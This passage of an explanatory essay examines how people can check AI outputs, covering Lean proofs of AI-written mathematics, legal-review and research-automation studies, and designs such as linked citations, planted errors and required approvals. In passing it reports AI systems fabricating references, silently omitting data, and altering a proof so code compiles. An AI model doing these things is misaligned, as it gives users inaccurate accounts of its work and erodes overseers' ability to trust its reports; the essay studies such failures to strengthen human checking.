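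Some of the hundreds of mathematical papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 came with Lean proofs that were correct but did not prove the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but Buzzard found that the main theorem in its Lean code was only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. By his count, about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code had code that did not even state the paper's main result. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw "includes Lean code" could easily have assumed so. Readers still had reason to prefer papers with Lean code, since the three papers retracted over a sign error by mid-November had none.

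Checking a smaller claim can also make people trust a larger one that hasn't been checked. In December OpenAI published six papers on four-dimensional spaces that resemble a sphere but differ from it in their smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted a proof that one such space exists. One is enough to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The papers also claim that there are infinitely many such spaces, which needs separate support.

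Even when the formal statement is right, the Lean proof may differ from the written argument. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that this happened with OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations with an outside force. An AI asked to translate a written proof can repair or replace a faulty step to make the code compile, so the written proof could be wrong even though the theorem is true. The paper also proves that no algorithm can resolve the ambiguities of mathematical prose in every case. This rules out a general automatic translator that is always faithful, but people can still compare a single formal statement with the sentence it translates.

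How hard that comparison is depends on the definitions. The company Axiom has published a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. About 5,600 lines of AI-written code define the terms in the theorem's statement, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked some of the most intricate definitions. He considers the proof by far the best evidence that the statement is right. Many mistakes in the definitions would have made the theorem false and therefore unprovable, so the proof is evidence against them. It is weaker evidence against mistakes that would have left the theorem true but changed its meaning.

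The Riemann hypothesis was easier in this respect because its formal statement was already in Mathlib, where experts had examined it. KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) points out that Alpöge therefore could not have worded the statement to suit his proof. Two separate tools then confirmed that his code proved exactly that statement.

### Where no certificate is known

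People can also state what a program should do and prove that it does it. For example, an AI translated the file-compression library zlib into Lean and proved that compressing and then decompressing any file below a certain size returns the original. This proof is far stronger than a test suite written by the model itself, because it covers every such file. But the theorem would also hold for a program that left every file unchanged and saved no space, so anyone relying on the proof has to notice what the specification leaves out.

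For most questions people ask AI, nobody knows how to write a complete specification or produce a certificate. The correctness of a matrix product depends only on the three matrices, but a diagnosis depends on the state of a patient's body, and the quality of advice depends partly on what the person wants and what happens later. A biopsy can test a diagnosis, but it is a new observation that someone has to make, so the model can't supply it with its answer.

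| Task | What a simple checker can confirm | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a timetable that obeys fixed rules | The whole answer | Whether the rules are the right ones |
| Multiplying large matrices | The whole answer, with a tiny chance of error | Whether the input data are correct |
| Proving a theorem | That the formal statement follows from the axioms | Whether the statement says what people meant |
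| Writing a program | That it meets a formal specification, given a proof | Whether the specification covers what users need |
| Quoting a source | That the words appear there | Whether they support the claim |
| Summarising a document | Individual figures and quotations | Omissions, emphasis and conflicting passages |
| Diagnosing an illness or giving advice | Isolated facts and calculations | Nearly everything else |

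How easily a result can be checked has little to do with how hard the task is. Mathematicians have failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years, yet a proof would be easier to certify than a summary of a 60-page contract. If the summary cites clause 14, the user can confirm what that clause says, but not whether an amendment elsewhere changes it. To rule that out, someone has to read the other 59 pages, which is the work the summary was meant to save.

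## Interfaces, model behaviour and working practices that keep checks independent

The people who build an assistant or set rules for its use can make it easier to compare a contract summary with the contract. They can show the relevant clause beside each claim, ask readers for their own answer before revealing the assistant's, or send a few contracts each month to someone who has not seen the summaries. No certificate can show that a summary is complete, and these measures can't guarantee a right answer. But they can raise the share of errors that people catch, and some can also be used to measure that share.

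### Exact passages beside each claim

When a company in the United States sues someone over an unpaid debt and the defendant does not respond, the court can issue a default judgment, which decides the case without a trial. Only 6 percent of defendants in debt collection cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County respond, so the court's staff are often the only people who check the company's papers. They have about four minutes for each case file, which averages 55 pages. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of an AI assistant built for this work.

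The assistant checks a fixed list of legal requirements, such as whether the company sued within four years of the last payment. For each one, a language model picks out quotations from the file. Ordinary software then searches for each quotation in the original document, discards any it can't find, and replaces the rest with text copied from the document. The model writes its recommendation from the remaining quotations. The reader sees "satisfied" or "not satisfied", a short explanation, and a link to the highlighted passage. The model can still choose the wrong passage, but the software should remove any passage it invents.

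Worledge and colleagues trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant. Each student reviewed 12 cases. With the assistant, average accuracy on a requirement rose from about 88 to 94 percent, a relative gain of 6 percent, and the time spent on it fell by 26 percent, from about 49 seconds to 37. The published rates imply roughly these totals for each group's 1,428 decisions:

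| | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Defects missed (out of 89) | 22 | 14 |
| Sound paperwork wrongly rejected (out of 1,339) | 144 | 76 |

Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. Students working alone had probably overlooked evidence in the 55 pages and concluded that it was missing. Confirming a highlighted date takes seconds instead of the minutes needed to find it in a long file. The gains were largest for requirements that involved such a search. Errors about the balance owed when the original lender wrote off the debt fell by 62 percent, while errors about whether two forms matched fell by only 5 percent.

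An assistant can prove that evidence is in a file by highlighting the passage. If it reports that the evidence is missing, it has no passage to highlight, so the reader still has to search the file.

Some of the gain may have come from deference. The assistant alone was right on about 93 percent of requirements, so students could have gained most of the improvement by accepting everything it recommended. They did catch most of its mistakes, but they accepted some that unaided students avoided. They were only about one point more accurate than the assistant alone, a difference that was not statistically significant, so they must also have overruled it in a number of cases where it was right.

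The experiment can't separate the effects of the citations and the recommendations, because one group had both and the other had neither. Worledge and colleagues describe an earlier study that comes closer to separating them. Nielsen and colleagues gave 206 law students legal complaints to read. AI highlighting in the original text cut reading time by 30 percent with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from directing readers to the right place in a document they can trust.

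A link to the passage behind "30 days" would help the contract user in the same way. It would open the payment clause, where the heading and surrounding text would show that the clause is not about notice. But the link would not reveal an amendment elsewhere in the contract.

Building and maintaining such a tool takes considerable work. Worledge and colleagues wrote a separate search and set of instructions for each step of the review, and someone has to revise them when the law changes.

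### Separately computed views of the same data

Software can check the figures in an output by recalculating them another way. Lee and colleagues, who watched novices make charts with ChatGPT, recommend showing each chart beside summary figures computed directly from the source data, or beside a second chart from a separate analysis. When they tried the same requests on other models, Claude's output gave the number of films analysed as 719, although the file had only 709 rows. A row count next to the chart would have exposed the error.

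A second view can also reveal a choice that the reader did not know the model had made. Suppose a file lists 10 films from 1990 with an average budget of $40 million, and 30 films from 2000 with an average of $30 million. The average budget fell by a quarter, but total spending rose from $400 million to $900 million. A chart of either measure looks fine alone, but a reader who sees both will realise that they answer different questions.

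The two views must not share the step that went wrong. If a model drops half the films before calculating anything, the average and the total will both describe the wrong set of films, and neither will expose the omission. Lee and colleagues therefore advise against reusing intermediate results. They did not test this design, but a later experiment on AI-assisted research tested something close to it.

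### Fixed code and human approval

*(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared two ways of using Claude Sonnet 4.6 to carry out social science studies, from choosing a question to drafting a paper. In the unsupervised version, the model wrote the code that prepared the data and calculated the results, and each stage led automatically to the next. In the supervised version, fixed programs did the calculations, and a human researcher had to approve the question, the method and publication. The researcher approved the question and the method before seeing the final results, so an attractive finding could not influence either decision.

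Three experts judged the outcome of 100 runs of each version. They found a critical failure in 72 percent of the unsupervised runs and 16 percent of the supervised ones. Invented references or other fabrications were the main defect in 21 unsupervised runs and 3 supervised runs.

The 16 percent figure makes supervision look better at producing sound research than it was. Zhu and colleagues counted a run as a success if the researcher refused to publish a flawed study, and only the supervised runs had someone who could refuse. The experts' ratings of the methods give a more cautious comparison. Supervision roughly halved the share of runs in which they judged the method for establishing cause and effect inadequate, from 69 percent to 35 percent.

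Another 80 runs tested the fixed code and the human approval separately, with 20 runs for each combination. The table shows how often runs failed.

| | Human approval | No human approval |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 20% | 35% |
| Code written by the model | 45% | 70% |

Each safeguard seems to help without the other, though 20 runs per combination can't show precisely how much.

One run illustrates how the safeguards work together. The system proposed comparing rural and urban people in China before and after a rural health insurance scheme began, to find out whether the scheme had affected inflammation. This method works only if the two groups were following similar trends beforehand, and a fixed statistical test showed that they were not. Early AI-written drafts understated the problem, but later rounds of AI review treated it as more serious. The researcher then refused to publish. Because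 the model had not written the test, the failed result gave the researcher an independent reason to refuse.

Supervision helped most with population registers from Qing-dynasty China, which rarely appear in published research. Failures fell from 88 to 16 percent on the registers and from 64 to 20 percent on a widely used modern survey of older Chinese adults. Approval may therefore be most valuable where the model's training helps least, but four datasets are too few to establish this.

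A run cost between $0.80 and $1.50 in model fees and took 20 to 25 minutes. Zhu and colleagues did not record how long the researchers spent on each approval or what they looked at, so their results can't show how much attention an approval needs to work.

### When approval takes one click

An approval step can require very little of the person approving. CoSLR, a literature review tool from Tampere University in Finland, uses AI agents to draft the search terms, analyse the papers and write a report. A researcher must approve the search, the choice of papers and the final report, but can pass each checkpoint with a single confirmation.

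In *Usable Is Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026), 63 people, mostly students and researchers, tried CoSLR for about 15 minutes and then rated how far they trusted its summaries and reports "without additional human checking". On a five-point scale, 22 people (35 percent) answered 4 or 5, 22 chose the middle, and 19 answered 1 or 2. People who expected the tool to save them more time tended to trust it more.

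These answers describe attitudes, and some participants may have taken "additional" to mean checking beyond the three checkpoints. The study also did not measure how accurate the reports were, so the trust may have been justified. But using a pleasant tool for fifteen minutes gave participants little evidence of the reports' accuracy, and the checkpoints did not require them to gather any.

Islam and colleagues recommend more demanding checkpoints at the stages where a missed error would do the most harm. For example, researchers might have to open a cited source or confirm particular claims against it. For a contract summary, an approval form could require the reviewer to enter the notice period and its page number. The reviewer could still copy both from the summary, so the form would work best if it hid the assistant's answer.

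### Asking for the user's answer first

Someone who has already read "30 days" may open the contract looking for the number 30. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested "cognitive forcing functions", interface features that make people think before they accept an AI's recommendation, for instance by having them reach their own answer first. According to Islam and colleagues, these features reduced overreliance, but people liked them less than interfaces that demanded less effort.

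Later studies offer indirect support. In the EduPanel study, teaching experts scored videos before they saw an AI's scores, and they were fairly good at spotting AI scores that had been altered. But no comparison group saw the AI's scores first, so scoring first may not be why the experts did well.

The study by Shi and colleagues gives a rough idea of the benefit of having people record their answers before seeing a model's, and of the extra checking this would require. Out of every 1,000 questions, people working without help correctly answered 127 that Sonnet got wrong, 56 more than people who saw its suggestions. If people had recorded their answers first, the record would have included all 127 of these correct answers, along with about 155 wrong answers to questions that Sonnet got right. Someone would then have had to use another source to settle at least 282 disagreements between person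 and model.

Answering first also requires some ability to answer. Lee and colleagues point out that such designs generally assume users can judge the evidence or reach a view of their own, which novices often can't do. Even a capable reader would have to search the contract before seeing the summary, and so would save no time on that question. The design therefore suits high-stakes decisions, or a small sample of routine ones.

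### Unaided samples and planted errors

The default-judgment study began with an audit in which law students, unaided, applied written guidelines to 188 cases where the Los Angeles court had already granted judgment. Three students reviewed each case, and the majority view counted. They found that 4 percent of the cases had major defects that should have prevented judgment, 10 percent should have led to a smaller award, and 32 percent had errors that the company should have corrected first. Six of 92 randomly sampled requests had major defects, but the court had rejected none. Its own records could not have revealed these defects, because they showed only that staff had approved every request.

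At an average of 14 minutes per review, the audit took about 130 hours. Planting known errors is a cheaper way to measure how well reviewers are doing. Suppose a law firm puts wrong notice periods into 50 of 1,000 summaries, keeps a list so that it can correct them afterwards, and finds that its reviewers catch 40. Their catch rate is 80 percent. If they also find 24 errors that the assistant made, the firm can estimate how many it made in all:

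estimated errors = errors found / catch rate = 24 / 0.8 = 30.

About six errors therefore remain. With only 50 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be between 67 and 89 percent, which would leave 3 to 12 errors.

The estimate will be much too low if the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones. If the reviewers catch only 40 percent of the assistant's own errors, the 24 they caught came from a total of 60, and 36 remain. This risk is serious, because language models in Tsui's experiments recovered from many planted errors but caught few natural ones. A firm should therefore plant copies of errors found in an unaided check of a sample, such as a payment period given in place of a notice period.

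The same tests can show whether an AI checker from another model family is worth using. Such a checker is much cheaper than a person, but it may make some of the same errors as the first model, and it must be given the contract itself.

### What a model can do

An assistant can also make its answers easier to check. Suppose a user asks whether it is sure that a contract's notice period is 30 days. The assistant could reply that it took the figure from a clause headed "Payment", that it did not look for amendments, and that the termination clause would settle the question. This gives the user something to check, which repeating the figure would not. If the assistant correctly reports where it found the figure and what it left unchecked, the user can see the problem even when the assistant has not recognised its mistake.

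These reports still come from the model, so they can be wrong. But a model's reports of uncertainty can be more informative than its reports of confidence, as they were for the terminal agents described earlier. A user who investigates a reported gap also looks at something outside the model.

A warning that an answer may be wrong has to vary with the answer to help people decide which answers to check. If an assistant adds "I may be wrong" to everything it writes, the warning is equally likely to accompany right and wrong answers, a likelihood ratio of 1. Warnings that vary with the model's confidence can help. Steyvers and colleagues found that people were better at judging whether answers were correct when the wording matched the model's internal confidence.

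### What developers aim for

Anthropic trains its Claude models on a constitution, a document that describes the values and behaviour it wants them to have. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith accept that people may rely on a source they can't easily verify, such as a good doctor or an encyclopedia. They say this trust is appropriate only if the source is reliable and the trust is sensitive to that reliability. They want Claude to help create conditions in which "human trust in AIs is suitably responsive to whether this trust is warranted".

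Even a user who always trusts an accurate assistant does not meet this standard. To meet it, the user would have to trust the assistant less if it became less accurate, which requires some evidence of how accurate it is. The sample audits and planted errors described above can provide that evidence.

OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. OpenAI introduced the current version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes two values that bear on checking. Under honesty and transparency, a model should be truthful about its knowledge, actions and uncertainty. Under human agency, it should strengthen people's ability to understand things and decide for themselves.

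The previous autumn's version (OpenAI, 2025) already recommended expressing uncertainty and giving users what they need to make informed decisions, as ways to limit the damage from a model's errors. An update in August 2026 added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the October version similar to its predecessor in philosophy and practice, and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on hard cases.

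Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the constitution's ideals, and that Anthropic will report the differences openly. OpenAI likewise says that its current models do not yet fully reflect the updated Spec, according to *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

The gap can be large. Experts in the chart study judged 32 of the novices' requests to ChatGPT ambiguous or otherwise faulty, and ChatGPT recognised a problem in only 8 of them. It also produced 42 charts that the experts considered unusable or hard to use. It identified none of these as faulty, though it suggested an optional improvement in 30 cases. When Lee and colleagues gave three models the same 60 opening requests, they counted 15 explanations of analysis or design choices from Gemini, 5 from Claude and 4 from ChatGPT. Claude also often omitted data points without disclosing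 it. These sessions took place before the October update and were not designed to test compliance with either document.

Developers could measure how sensitive users' trust is to reliability by comparing how often users accept right and wrong answers. If users accept 95 percent of the right answers and 90 percent of the wrong ones, their trust hardly depends on reliability. If a new interface or style of answer lowers acceptance of wrong answers to 30 percent without changing acceptance of right ones, trust has become much more sensitive. Developers could use this test to learn how a model affects its users, which they cannot learn from a description of its intended behaviour.

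### Friction, routine and fading skill

Buçinca's study found that people dislike extra steps, and those who use AI to save time may skip them. But a well-designed check can save effort, as it did when law students worked faster and more accurately with the assistant's citations.

A cheaper check can also be worthwhile where a thorough one is not. In the earlier example of an improved assistant, a 15-minute check cost $15 and saved only $13.60 on average. Suppose a link to the cited clause lets the user check the notice period in one minute, at a cost of $1. This check misses every subtle error but catches 90 percent of the obvious ones, or 3.6 errors per 1,000 summaries. At $2,000 per error, it saves an average of $7.20 per summary, so it is worth making every time.

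More demanding steps can then be reserved for decisions where an error would be serious. Some users may welcome them. About 70 percent of CoSLR's participants said they would prefer more options to intervene manually, although they might not use them.

Another objection is that approval becomes routine. The Los Angeles court approved all 92 requests in the random sample, including the six with major defects, so approval can become routine without any AI. A record with no refusals may mean that everything was in order or that nobody was looking closely, and planting errors can show which.

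Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert. In the programming study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants seemed to catch more hidden defects right after a visible failure, but not for long. If the effect is that brief, occasional planted errors would work better than a single training session.

The objection about fading skill is harder to answer. Bainbridge raised it about automation in general, and Lee and colleagues raise it about charts but don't test it. The law students used the assistant for only a few hours, too short for such a loss to appear. Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study with the court, partly because reliance may change with long use.

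A loss of skill would matter, since advanced programmers fixed far more of the hidden defects than beginners did. Regularly checking samples without the assistant would give reviewers some practice, and a drop in their accuracy on those samples would reveal a decline in skill. How much practice they need is unknown.

The table shows how fully each design blocks the four ways a system can take over the check. "Partly" means the design helps but leaves a common way for errors to get through, and "measures" means it shows how often errors get through.

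| Design | The system or a similar one judges | The system supplies the standard | The output seems plausible | The user sees no reason to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact passages linked to the source | Yes, if the user reads them | Partly: the system chooses the passages | Partly | Partly: checking is quicker |
| Separately computed views | Yes, for the figures they cover | Yes, if they share no faulty step | Partly | Partly: mismatches are visible |
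| Human approval by a single click | Partly | No | No | No |
| Human approval that requires evidence | Yes | Partly: the evidence must come from outside | Partly | Yes, at that stage |
| The user's answer first | Yes, if the user can answer | Yes, if the user works from the source | Yes, for the first answer | Partly: the user may still defer |
| Unaided samples | Yes, for the sample | Yes, for the sample | Yes, for the sample | Partly: errors found give a reason |
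| Planted errors | Measures | Measures, if reviewers see the same evidence as usual | Measures | Measures, and may renew attention |
| A checker from another model family | Partly: errors overlap | No, unless it reads the source | Partly | Partly: disagreements prompt a look |
| A model that states what it left unchecked and where to look | Partly: the report may be wrong | Partly, if the user follows it to the source | Partly | Partly, if its warnings vary with the answer |
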